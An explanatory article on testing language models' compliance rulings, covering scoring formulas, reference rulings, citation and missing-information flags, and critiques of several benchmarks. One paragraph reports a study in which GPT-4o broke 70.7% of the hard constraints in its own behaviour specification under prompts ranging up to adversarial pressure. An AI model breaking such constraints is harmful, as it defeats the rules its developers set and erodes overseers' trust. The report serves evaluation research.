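# Testing language models on compliance decisions: scoring rulings, cited rules and missing-information flags against reference rulings

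## What a policy-grounded test asks of a model

A policy-grounded test measures how well a language model applies written rules to specific facts. The model receives a policy, such as a statute, a regulation or an organisation's handbook, along with a case (the facts of one claim or request) and a question about it. The model must return a ruling, such as "compliant", "non-compliant" or "cannot be decided yet". Many tests also require it to cite the rules behind the ruling and identify any missing facts on which the ruling depends. A grader (a program, a person or another model) then compares the answer with a reference ruling, which the test's makers treat as correct.

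A benchmark is a fixed collection of such cases, with reference rulings and a scoring method. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine public benchmarks, whose subjects include income tax, airline baggage, basketball trades and the property a debtor can shield from creditors. Their answers can be a plain yes or no, an amount of money, a conditional answer ("yes, if the employer agrees") or a request for more information.

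### Who would use the rulings

Expense claims are the most everyday use. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes a product that checks each card transaction and reimbursement against a company's written expense policy. The product recommends approval, rejection or human review, and shows the policy text behind its recommendation. Ramp reports that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% with accuracy above 99%, but does not explain how accuracy was measured. A customer checking that figure would need something like the tests described here.

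Lenders make the same kind of decision when they check an application against their lending criteria, as do privacy officers when they assess whether a planned use of customer data is lawful. Governments have also started using AI to help with such decisions. AP (2026) reported in March that Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a $2.6 million Google-run tool for unemployment benefit appeals, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The tool reviews the hearing record and the relevant law, then drafts a ruling that a human referee must sign.

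Between 2026 and 2031, companies will use AI to help review some coverage requests for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The requests are for selected services that the government considers prone to fraud and waste, according to the American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a suitably licensed clinician to confirm every refusal.

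The referee and the clinician have to check a ruling without redoing the whole job, and they can start from the cited rule. Citations also make it possible to spot errors that wouldn't be visible in a bare "denied". When Nevada tried its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law, according to The Nevada Independent. The agency says it has fixed this.

The law often requires the citation anyway. For employee benefit plans in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure* requires a refusal notice to give the specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them, and any further material the claimant needs to supply, with an explanation of why it matters. A model must produce nearly the same output in the fullest tests. If an urgent health claim arrives with too little information to decide, the plan has at most 24 hours to tell the claimant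 exactly what is missing. Similarly, for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content of notice* (1979) states that a notice must identify the specific regulations that support the action, or the change in law that requires it.

### The travel handbook

An invented company handbook with four rules is enough to show how the task works.

- **R1.** The company reimburses hotels up to $200 a night.
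- **R2.** The company reimburses a higher cost if a manager approved it before the trip.
- **R3.** Employees must file claims within 30 days of their return.
- **R4.** The company accepts a late claim only if the employee was on medical leave.

Much of what companies write is less tidy than this. Ramp looked at 10,000 expense policies and found that only 48% set a submission deadline and only 65% specify when an employee needs a receipt. When a policy leaves out rules like these, a model can have every fact about a trip and still have no rule to apply.

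In each of the cases below the question is whether the company should reimburse the hotel in full.

An employee paid $180 a night and filed the claim 12 days after returning. The price is under the $200 limit in R1, so R2 doesn't apply. Twelve days is within the 30 that R3 allows, so R4 doesn't apply either. The ruling is to approve the claim under R1 and R3.

Another employee also paid $180 a night, which satisfies R1, but filed 45 days after returning, 15 days past the R3 deadline. The only exception to that deadline, R4, requires medical leave, which this employee did not take. The ruling is to refuse the claim.

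For that refusal, citing both R3 and R4 seems better than citing R3 alone, because R3 sets the deadline but does not rule out the exception. Someone could still argue that R3 is enough. The test's makers have to settle this when they write the reference citation, the set of rules they treat as governing the case. Their choice determines whether a model that cites only R3 gains or loses credit.

A third employee paid $260 a night and filed after 10 days. The claim form contains nothing about approval. The filing date satisfies R3, but the price is $60 over the R1 limit, so the ruling depends on R2. The company pays the full $260 if a manager approved the cost before the trip; otherwise it pays $200 and the employee pays the rest. The policy and the stated facts allow both outcomes, so the case is underdetermined and the right ruling is "cannot be decided yet".

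A good answer also names the missing fact, and this is the missing-information flag: did a manager approve the higher cost before the trip? The last three words matter, since approval given afterwards would not satisfy R2. (Some organisations treat an unrecorded approval as no approval. Under that convention the ruling becomes a refusal, but this handbook has no such rule.)

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the question were whether the company owes at least $200 a night, the answer for the $260 claim would be yes, whatever the manager did. Xiao and Cai found an error of this kind in a real benchmark. Two of its records share a policy and a set of facts about who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. The first question is who can come. The second is who, apart from a colleague and the union representative, can come if the employer's human-resources policy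 allows it. The reference answer to the second question still lists the colleague and the union representative.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into four abilities, and deciding the $260 claim takes all four. The model has to work out what each rule requires and when it applies. It has to match the facts to the conditions and judge whether the evidence supports each condition, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved, as with the manager's approval. It then has to combine those judgments, taking exceptions into account. Finally, it has to set out its grounds so that someone else can check them.

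Commercial tools tend to be vaguer about unresolved cases. Ramp's product returns "requires review" when it is uncertain, when context is missing, and when the policy itself calls for a human. An employee with a $260 hotel bill could supply missing context by forwarding the manager's email, but can't tell from the label alone that this would help. It is therefore worth scoring whether a model names the missing fact as well as whether it withholds a ruling.

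### Two neighbouring kinds of test

A model that rules correctly on other people's conduct may still break rules that bind the model itself, so a separate line of testing checks its own compliance. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracts the obligations from a rulebook and writes four prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. Another model then judges whether the responses complied. By this measure, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour.

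The two kinds of test draw on different rules. Rhodes and Singer keep an obligation only if an AI assistant could obey or break it in a single response or action. They kept 68.0% of the obligations in AI companies' specifications but only 25.4% of those in financial conduct regulation, because regulation mostly binds firms. Most of the travel handbook's rules would probably be excluded too, since they bind the company and its employees, but a ruling test can still use them.

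The tau2-bench benchmark has AI agents handle customer-service tasks under a written policy. A system that checks whether an agent followed the policy is itself ruling on a case, with the record of the agent's actions as the facts. This is hard to do well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic ways of judging policy compliance on tau2-bench, and none of them beat always answering "compliant".

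Answering questions about rules is the other related task. The answers to "What is the hotel limit?" and "How long do I have to file?" are in the handbook, and neither question requires a ruling on anybody's claim. The same is true of a legal question such as how long a tenant has to appeal an eviction. Ramp offers this as a separate service, in which employees text questions such as what their dinner budget is when travelling. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a similar assistant for students. Graders scored its answers from 0 to 2 on both groundedness in the retrieved policy text and correctness, and with a small model the human averages were 1.63 and 1.24. Both are worth measuring, but a model can find and report the right passage without being able to tell whether a given person meets its conditions.

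### Supplied and remembered rules

Some tests include the rules in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Others name a law and rely on the model having learned it in training. If the rules were in the prompt, a wrong ruling means that the model misread or misapplied them. If they were not, the model may never have learned the relevant section, or may have learned a version that the legislature has since amended.

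Testing a model on an organisation's private rules largely removes the doubt about whether it is relying on memory, because it has had no chance to memorise them. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote nine prohibitions for a technology company and gathered 225 requests that employees might send to its AI system. The model receives the prohibitions and must name the one each request violates, if any. One prohibition covers requests for access to session cookies or temporary session files. A matching harmless request asks for somewhere to keep working files temporarily, so a model that reacts to the word "temporary" will wrongly flag it as a violation.

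A model given the text might still rely on common practice instead. Ramp reports that submission deadlines in real expense policies are usually around 14 days, while R3 allows 30. A claim filed on day 20 would therefore be a useful test case, because a model that follows the handbook would accept the date and one that relies on common practice would refuse it. Such a case is harder to construct for a famous statute, because the supplied text mostly matches what the model learned in training.

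The worst arrangement is a test that appears to supply all the rules but leaves one out. Suppose the prompt contained R1, R3 and R4 but not R2, and the case was a $260 hotel with a manager's prior approval. The reference ruling, written from the full handbook, is to approve. A model that applies only the rules it received refuses the extra $60 and is marked wrong. Xiao and Cai found a real example in LegalBench, a large collection of legal-reasoning tasks. In one of its tax cases, the full statute supports the reference ruling, but the excerpt given to the model omits the tax-rate schedule needed to reach it. A model may pass this case because it remembers the rates, and failing it doesn't show that a model can't apply them.

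### Reference rulings and validity

Reference rulings come from a program, from experts or from past real decisions. Someone can write the handbook as a few lines of code that compute the ruling from the price, the filing date, the approval and the leave. The tax portion of RuleArena, one of the nine audited benchmarks, gets its reference answers from code in this way. Experts can apply vaguer rules, but they may disagree. R4, for example, leaves open whether three days of medical leave in the middle of the filing period would excuse a late claim. A single expert labeled the 600 cases in *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), which cover areas such as data protection, procurement and workplace AI. Past decisions, such as the old appeals Nevada used, have the advantage of being made on real files, but they also carry over the original officials' mistakes. Nevada's contract with Google set a further standard,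 a 90 percent success rate. According to Carson Now, this means that state workers consider the ruling correct nine times out of ten. The workers are judging the tool's output, and that judgment is easier to sway than a reference fixed beforehand.

A test is valid here if its score measures how correctly the model applies the policy. Xiao and Cai say that a higher score should reflect decisions better supported by the supplied policy and facts. The score is too low when a model loses marks for following the rules, because the reference ruling is wrong or the grader misreads a good answer. It is too high when a model reaches the reference ruling without applying the policy correctly. For example, a model that refused every claim would be right about a claim barred for lateness. Zhao and colleagues give a subtler example, in which two answers both correctly reject a claim. One rejects it for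 a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy never covered the loss. A grader that looks only at the ruling gives both full marks, yet the model that gave the first answer would wrongly refuse the next claimant who has a waiver and is covered.

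## How label, citation and missing-information scores are calculated

For each answer, a grader records whether the ruling matches the reference ruling, which of the cited rules belong to the reference citation, and whether the model flagged a missing fact. The benchmark's makers then combine hundreds of these marks into a few scores. They can use several formulas, and their choice can change which model ranks first. Ten claims under the travel handbook are enough to show most of the differences between the formulas.

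### Label agreement on ten claims

Of the ten reference rulings, five are approvals, three are refusals and two are "cannot be decided yet", because those two claims lack a fact needed for a ruling. A model correctly approves five claims and refuses two of the three it should refuse. It also approves the third, along with the two claims that cannot be decided yet.

| Reference ruling | Model approves | Model refuses | Model flags a missing fact | Total |
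|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cannot be decided yet | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of rulings that match the reference:

accuracy = matching rulings / all cases = 7/10 = 0.70

A program that approved every claim would score 5/10, or 0.50. The accuracy of a constant answer is the share of cases for which that answer is right, so if nine claims in ten deserved approval, the same program would score 0.90. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of the best constant answer.

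Cohen's kappa builds a correction for chance into the score:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rulings would match if the model kept its overall proportions but assigned its rulings at random. The model approves 80% of claims and the reference approves 50%, so both would approve the same claim 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the time. Both would refuse 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the time. The model never withholds a ruling, so chance agreement is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. Kappa is then 0.24/0.54, or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for a model that matches every reference ruling and 0 for one that always gives the same ruling.

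*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains that an extra error can sometimes raise kappa, because the error also changes the chance term.

Macro-F1 gives each type of ruling equal weight, however rare it is. The calculation starts with three numbers for each type:

precision = times the model gave this ruling correctly / times the model gave it

recall = times the model gave this ruling correctly / cases whose reference is this ruling

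F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For approvals, precision is 5/8 and recall is 5/5, so F1 is 0.77. For refusals, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.80. For "cannot be decided yet", recall is 0/2, so F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, about 0.52. A model that always approved would have a macro-F1 of 0.22.

Precision for the third ruling is 0/0 because the model never gave that ruling. Counting its F1 as zero gives an average of 0.52, while leaving it out gives 0.78 for the same ten answers. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which tests models on accessibility rules for websites, reports such ratios as unavailable.

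Two different formulas are also called macro-F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall across the classes first and then combine the two averages. The second formula gives 0.55 on the ten claims instead of 0.52. The gap can reach 0.5 in extreme cases, and the two formulas can rank systems differently. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 contest that developed its system with one formula before learning that the organisers used the other. He also checked 42 overview papers from recent language-processing contests and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric.

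Opitz is fairly positive about macro recall, the average of the recalls, because it doesn't depend on the mix of cases. The travel model's macro recall is (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3, or 0.56. If we add ten more undecidable claims and the model approves them all, its accuracy drops to 0.35 but its macro recall stays at 0.56. This makes macro recall useful when nobody knows what mix of claims the model will meet. However, macro recall and accuracy can rank systems differently. In a 2017 contest on classifying the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked systems by macro recall, and the system with the highest accuracy among the top eight came fifth.

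### Flag precision and recall

For missing-information flags, the natural scores treat each case as a yes-or-no question:

flag precision = flags on underdetermined cases / all flags

flag recall = flags on underdetermined cases / all underdetermined cases

The travel model raised no flags, so its flag recall is 0/2 = 0 and its flag precision is undefined. This is probably the most important fact about the model, and its accuracy of 0.70 does not show it. A stricter version of both scores counts a flag as correct only if it names the right fact, so a vague request for "more information" about the $260 hotel would not count.

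Accuracy is particularly misleading for flags because underdetermined cases tend to be rare. The travel model never flagged a claim, yet its flag accuracy is 0.80 because eight of the ten claims needed no flag. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found the same pattern. It counted a "not enough information" answer as correct when a search had failed to retrieve the relevant article. Most searches succeeded, so accuracy was high, but precision and recall were low for every model.

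Conversely, a model that flags all ten claims has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.20, so the two scores need to be reported together.

Some papers use "recall" for something broader. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science in two versions, one with the correct option and one without it. Both versions let the model abstain. Their recall is:

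abstention recall = correct abstentions / (correct abstentions + all wrong answers)

The denominator of the abstention formula includes wrong answers to questions that did have a correct option. If the travel model had flagged one of its two undecidable claims, flag recall would be 1/2 = 0.50, but the abstention formula would give 1/3 = 0.33, because its denominator also includes the claim that the model should have refused. Anyone comparing flag recall across papers has to check which formula each paper uses.

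A model that always abstained would have had a higher abstention F1 than any model in the Arctic study. Half of the questions had no correct option, so its precision would be 0.50 and its recall 1.00, for an F1 of 0.667. The best model, ChatGPT Astra, scored 0.618. Comparing each question with and without its correct option is more informative than the F1. Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option and on only 11.1 percentage points more when that option was removed, so most of its abstentions did not depend on whether a correct answer was available.

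### Scoring the citation

Citation scores compare two sets of rules, the set the model cited and the reference citation:

citation precision = cited rules that are in the reference citation / all cited rules

citation recall = cited rules that are in the reference citation / all rules in the reference citation

exact-set match = 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0

Suppose a manager approved a $260 hotel before the trip, and the only question is whether the company will cover the price. The reference citations are R1 (the $200 limit) and R2 (the exception for prior approval). A model approves the claim and cites R1 and R3 (the filing deadline). One of its two citations is correct, so precision is 1/2. It cited one of the two governing rules, so recall is also 1/2. F1 is 0.50 and the exact-set match is 0.

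The scores treat citing R3 and leaving out R2 as equal mistakes, but leaving out R2 is worse. Citing R3 is unnecessary but harmless. R2 is the only rule that justifies the approval, and without it, a reviewer who followed the citation would conclude that the company owes just $200.

Citing every rule in the handbook would raise the F1 to 0.67, because recall would rise to 1.00 while precision stayed at 0.50. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) prevents this by scoring only the first article the model cites. This makes sense when one article is enough to answer the question, but for the $260 hotel it would give full credit for citing R1 without checking for R2.

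Precision also depends on the reference citation being complete. If the test's makers overlooked an acceptable rule, a model that cites it loses marks for a correct citation. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, ran a contest in which systems checked claims against Wikipedia and cited the sentences that settled each one. Afterwards, volunteers reviewed submitted evidence for 618 of the claims and found 308 valid sets of sentences that the reference had missed. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later benchmark of this kind, therefore leaves precision out of its main score and instead limits how much evidence a system may submit. The makers of a test on a four-rule handbook could list every acceptable set of rules and keep precision, but this is much harder for a long statute. A long statute also raises the question of partial credit for citing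 the right article but the wrong paragraph, which a later section covers.

Citation scores also depend on how they are averaged. Suppose a model cites one rule for one claim, which is correct, and four rules for another, of which one is correct. Averaging the two precisions gives (1.00 + 0.25)/2 = 0.63. Pooling the citations gives 2/5 = 0.40, because the claim with more citations counts for more. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which uses German constitutional court decisions, reports both averaged and pooled scores. In its per-sentence average, a sentence scores 1.0 when neither the reference nor the model gives a citation. This is fair, but a model that never cites anything gets full marks on every sentence that has no citation in the reference. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, averages within each question, then within each of 17 legal domains,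 then across the domains, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. An answer that its program can't parse scores zero on every citation measure, so the scores mix formatting failures with legal ones.

### Ruling and citation together

Separate averages don't show whether the right rulings and the right citations belong to the same answers. If 70% of a model's rulings are right and 70% of its answers carry the full reference citation, then the share with both could be anything from 40% to 70%. A joint score measures it directly:

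joint score = cases with the right ruling and the full reference citation / all cases

The travel model made seven correct rulings out of ten, so its accuracy is 0.70. If only four of those seven include the full reference citation, its joint score is 4/10 = 0.40.

Thorne and colleagues used a score like this to rank their contest. A system had to give the right label and at least one complete set of evidence, and extra sentences did not lower its score. The team with the best evidence F1 came fourth with a precision of 92%, while the runner-up had a precision of 22%. The label "not enough information" needed no evidence and applied to a third of the test claims, so a system that always gave it would have scored 33.33%, beating eight of the 23 teams. A compliance test can prevent this by requiring the model to name the missing fact in underdetermined cases.

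A softer joint score gives partial credit for the citation:

softer joint score = average over all cases of (1 if the ruling is right, otherwise 0) × citation F1

This score is (4 + 1.5)/10 = 0.55 if the travel model's four full citations include no extra rules and its other three correct rulings each have a citation F1 of 0.50, as in the $260 example.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the softer version on questions about Chinese, Californian and German law. On questions about a single jurisdiction, Gemini 3.1 chose the right answer every time and GPT-5.6 did so 99.6% of the time, but their joint scores were only 46.1% and 59.8%. Llama 3.3, an older model with 96.1% accuracy, also beat Gemini on the joint score, with 50.4%. When nearly every model gets nearly every ruling right, differences in the joint score come almost entirely from the citations.

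### Thirteen methods and one composite score

*Policy-as-Skill* runs into nearly all of these problems. It compares 13 methods on its 600 expert-labelled cases. One method is keyword search, which copies matching policy text. The others give each case to the same language model, Gemma 4, and most also give it passages retrieved from the policies. Four of these are versions of the paper's own system, two of which add a rule-based controller that can overrule the model.

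The reference ruling is "needs review" in 272 cases, "not allowed" in 173 and "conditional" in 155. A separate yes-or-no field records whether a person must look at the case, and the reference answer is yes in 453 cases. The last row of the table uses these counts to show how a program would score if it always answered "needs review" and always requested a person. This program is not one of the 13 methods.

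| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for requesting a person | "Citation precision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.285 | 0.186 | 0.689 | 1.000 |
| Best conventional method (model plus retrieved passages) | 0.498 | 0.323 | 0.695 | 0.994 |
| Paper's system with citation and audit checks | 0.538 | 0.346 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Same system plus the controller | 0.612 | 0.306 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
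| Always "needs review" | 0.453 | 0.208 | 0.860 | no citations |

The constant answer, which sends every case to a person, is more accurate than eight of the 13 methods. Its F1 for requesting a person is higher than that of all 13, the best of which scored 0.855. This weakens the paper's finding that its system is much better at sending cases to people, since the system's F1 is about the same as the constant answer's. Macro-F1 is harder to raise here by giving the same answer every time, and by that measure the constant answer beats only keyword search.

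The controller raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. It changed 401 rulings: 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong ruling to another. Nearly all of the benefit came from the 150 cases about conflicts between policies, where accuracy rose by 59.3 points to 1.000. The reference ruling in every one of those cases is "needs review", so giving that answer every time would also have scored 1.000. On risk classification, accuracy fell by 23.3 points. Across all cases except the policy conflicts, the system was right 58.2% of the time without the controller and 48.2% with it. The developers had studied errors on these 600 cases while building the controller, so the overall gain may be overstated.

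In this paper, "citation precision" measures only whether a citation points to text that the search retrieved, which is different from its meaning in the $260 hotel example. If a search returned all four handbook rules, a model could justify an approval by citing the medical-leave rule and still score 1.000. That explains how keyword search gets a perfect citation score while giving the wrong ruling more than 70% of the time. The paper also reports how many of the expected policy references each method found, which is closer to the citation recall defined above. Keyword search scores 0.965 on that measure, so finding the right rules is evidently easier in this test than giving the right ruling.

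The paper then combines scores for the decision, the evidence, governance, and similarity to the reference answer into a single "governance-readiness" score. The choice of weights is subjective, so the researchers tried all 286 ways to divide the total weight among the four components in steps of a tenth. The full system with the controller came first under 35.1% of the weightings. Keyword search, the least accurate of the 13 methods, came first under 33.9%.

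### When a composite misleads

A weighted sum lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another. That is fine for some purposes but a poor fit for compliance decisions, where refusing a valid claim is wrong however well-sourced the refusal is. *Policy-as-Skill* presents an extreme case in which keyword search can earn evidence marks without making a sensible decision, and will rank first if evidence is weighted heavily enough. The paper treats the composite score as secondary for this reason.

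*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment, is a milder case. Half of its composite score depends on whether the verdict matches the reference, and graders also score the written explanation out of 100. Explanations by Claude Opus 5 averaged 93.34 when its verdict matched and 91.34 when it didn't. If the explanation supplies the other half of the composite, a typical wrong verdict still scores about 46 out of 100. The joint scores above avoid this by multiplying, so a wrong ruling gets zero regardless of what the model wrote to support it.

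Changing the weights in a composite score doesn't always change the ranking. Rhodes and Singer, who test whether models obey rules that bind the models themselves, drew 10,000 random sets of weights for three of their measures, and the order of the models never changed because it was the same on all three. This suggests checking whether the components rank the models in the same order before publishing a composite. If they do, the choice of weights won't affect the ranking, but the composite adds little to it. Otherwise, the weights can determine which model ranks first, and the makers of the benchmark need a reason for their weights that doesn't come from the results.

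There is still a decent case for a single number, because a company that buys one tool has to rank the candidates. If the benchmark supplies six separate scores, the buyer will combine them anyway, probably in their head and without writing down the weights. Rhodes and Singer argue that the problem is authority, since researchers have no standing to fix the weights for every policy, while an organisation can fix them for its own. They also point out that the best single number may not be a composite. For their purposes, they suggest the share of strict obligations that a model keeps under adversarial pressure, which needs no weights across measures. For rulings, the joint score could serve as the single number.

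### Putting a price on each error

An organisation that knows roughly what its errors cost can do better than choosing weights by feel. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends expected cost, a standard tool of decision theory:

expected cost = total cost of all the model's decisions / number of cases

The evaluator first assigns a penalty to each combination of reference ruling and model decision. Scoring by accuracy is equivalent to giving every error a penalty of 1 and every correct decision a penalty of 0, because the expected penalty is then one minus accuracy.

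Suppose the travel company decides that a wrong approval costs 4 units, because it rarely recovers the money. A wrong refusal costs 2, mostly in complaints and rework, and an unnecessary question to the employee costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. The travel model made three wrong approvals, so its total cost is 12 and its expected cost is 1.2 per claim.

Ferrer then divides the model's cost, 12, by the cost of the best constant answer. Over the ten claims, always approving would cost 20, always refusing 14, and always asking for more information 8, so the result is 12/8 = 1.5. A result above 1 means the model does worse than the best constant answer. Under these costs, the company would do better to send every claim back with a question than to use this model, which is 70% accurate. The model does better only if a needless question costs more than 1.5 units.

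The same table can include citations, because the decisions it lists don't have to match the possible reference rulings. The company can list "approve with the full citation" and "approve with an incomplete citation" as separate decisions, and split refusals the same way. If an incomplete citation on a correct ruling takes half a unit of a reviewer's time, the travel model's three such rulings add 1.5 to its total.

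*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also recommends expected cost for systems whose output is a decision, and advises against F-scores. One reason, according to Ferrer, is that when two systems have the same expected cost, the F-score favours the one that raises more flags, whether or not the flags are correct. This tendency lets "always request a person" beat every method in *Policy-as-Skill*.

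The costs and the mix of cases are guesses, but both are easy to change in the formula. Ferrer suggests replacing the proportions in the test with those the organisation expects. Suppose that out of 100 real claims, 90 deserve approval, 8 deserve refusal and 2 lack a fact. If the travel model keeps its error rates, it will wrongly approve a third of the 8 and both of the 2, at a cost of about 19 units. Always asking would cost 98, and the best constant answer, approving everything, would cost 40. The model looked worse than useless on the ten claims, but here it would cost the company about half as much as approving everything. That estimate relies on an error rate measured on just three refusals. If the model had got one more of them wrong, the cost would be about 29.

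## Tests whose reference rulings are computed by a program

To compute any of these scores, someone must first work out the right ruling for every case. The easiest way to do that for thousands of cases is to write the policy as a program and run it on the facts of each case. The program always gives the same ruling on the same facts, even if it misstates the policy.

### Building a test from the travel handbook

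The first step is to encode the rules, which takes only a few lines for the travel handbook:

```
decide(price, days, approved, leave):
    rules = [R3]
    if days > 30:
        rules = rules + [R4]
        if not leave: return "refuse", rules
    rules = rules + [R1]
    if price > 200:
        rules = rules + [R2]
        if not approved: return "refuse", rules
    return "approve", rules

reference(case):
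    run decide for every way of filling in the case's blanks
    if every run gives the same ruling:
        store the ruling and the rules used
    else:
        store "cannot be decided yet"
        store the blanks that change the ruling
```

Here "refuse" means refusing to pay for the hotel in full. Approval and medical leave can each be yes, no or blank, where blank means that the case doesn't mention them. For the $260 hotel with no word about approval, `decide` runs twice. It approves the claim if the manager approved the price and refuses it otherwise, so `reference` stores "cannot be decided yet" and names the approval as the missing fact. (Some reference programs treat every unstated fact as false, which would turn this case into a refusal.)

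Next, the test's makers generate facts. Suppose they use four prices ($180, $200, $201 and $260), four filing dates (12, 30, 31 and 45 days after the trip), and all three values for approval and for leave. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 cases. The program approves 64, refuses 44 and marks 36 as underdetermined. If the company shortens its deadline to 20 days, the makers change one number and run the program again.

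The program also stores the rules it used as the reference citation, so the citation depends on the order of the checks. Suppose a claim is late and too expensive, and has neither leave nor approval. The program stops at the deadline check and stores R3 and R4. A model that refuses the claim under R1 and R2 has an equally good reason, but its citation scores zero. To prevent this, the test's makers have to store every set of rules that would justify the ruling.

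Finally, the makers turn each record into prose. A template might produce "Dana paid $260 a night and filed her claim 10 days after returning", and leave out the sentence about approval when that field is blank. A language model would write more varied prose, but it might add a phrase such as "with her manager's blessing", which would fill in the missing fact and make the stored ruling wrong.

### From hand-written cases to generated ones

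The design goes back at least to SARA, a set of US tax questions introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). SARA contains nine sections of the tax code and 376 hand-written cases. In 100 cases, the model must work out how much tax somebody owes. In the other 276, it gets a statement, such as that a taxpayer's exemption under a particular section is $4,000, and must decide whether the statement follows from the law and the facts.

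SARA's makers translated the sections and the cases by hand into Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), the Prolog version answers every question correctly. This shows that the program agrees with the labels, but both could still misread the tax code. The text is also easier than the real code. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes the sections as edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and *LegalBench* (2023) calls them "pruned and simplified". Even so, the GPT-3 study left out the hundred questions about tax amounts because the model was so poor at reasoning with large numbers.

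Hand-written cases are slow to produce. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024) used scripts to generate most of the cases in *RuleArena*. They collected 95 rules on American Airlines baggage fees, US income tax and trades between NBA basketball teams. For baggage and tax, they translated the rules into scripts, randomly generated passengers and taxpayers, and ran the scripts to compute the fee or tax. The basketball rules were too varied for this, so people who knew them wrote 216 cases and listed the rules each one needs.

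RuleArena also calculates precision and recall for the rules a model used, in the same way as for citations. Its application correctness score is the share of those rules that the model applied correctly. The models don't list their citations, so another model, GPT-4o, identifies the rules used in each answer.

These scores can be high while the final answer is usually wrong. On the easiest tax cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 1.000 and an application correctness of 0.964, but got only 32% of the amounts right, because one slip anywhere in a long calculation spoils the total. The strongest model at the time, o1-preview, got 72% of the easiest tax cases right and 19% of the hardest. On the easiest basketball cases its precision was 0.742, its recall 0.502 and its accuracy 44%. (None of these runs included a worked example.)

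The rules that models most often overlooked were mostly ones that apply only in some cases. For instance, the airline charges $200 for a bag that is too heavy and $30 for one that is too large, but only the higher fee for a bag that is both. A model added the two fees.

Every model had a precision of 1.000 on baggage and tax. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the clarity of the rules. The way precision was measured probably also contributed, because in those two domains GPT-4o filled in a form based on the correct calculation, which left little room to record an irrelevant rule. For basketball, where GPT-4o went through a list of all the rules, precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.75.

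Better rule scores did not always come with more accurate rulings. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 405B's rule recall on the hardest basketball cases from 0.297 to 0.461, but the accuracy of its rulings fell from 28% to 10%. There were only 46 of these cases, but Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern across the harder basketball problems.

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates test cases about the property that a bankrupt person can protect from creditors, such as up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. The limits differ between states, and the applicable state depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. Experts encoded federal law and the law of five states, and labelled more than 500 possessions with every exemption that covers them. A program then invents a debtor with former homes and possessions, and searches the legally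 valid ways of using the exemptions for the one that protects the most value. Language models suggested phrasings for the prose templates, and a legal professional screened them.

The dataset has 9,765 cases covering five tasks, which range from working out which state's law applies to drawing up the best full plan. The researchers tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. On the full-plan task, GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.933 in the basic set to 0.404 in the advanced set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on the advanced version of that task, at 0.518. No model scored above 0.63 on any advanced task.

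A generator can also change one thing at a time, which is hard to do with real files. Raising the number of possessions from two to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the full plan by only 0.034, so the size of the estate can't explain the drop on its own. The number of former homes mattered more. The reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) were nearly perfect when the debtor had one home and only slightly worse with two, but increasing the number from three to four lowered all their scores by at least 0.145. Irrelevant details barely affected the strongest models on the first four tasks, but the same details lowered their scores on the full plan.

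Four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the unprotected total when the prompt included the reference answers to earlier steps. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training had accustomed these models to reasoning from start to finish. Xiao and Cai later found that some of the supplied amounts contradict the final reference answers, which may also have contributed to the decline.

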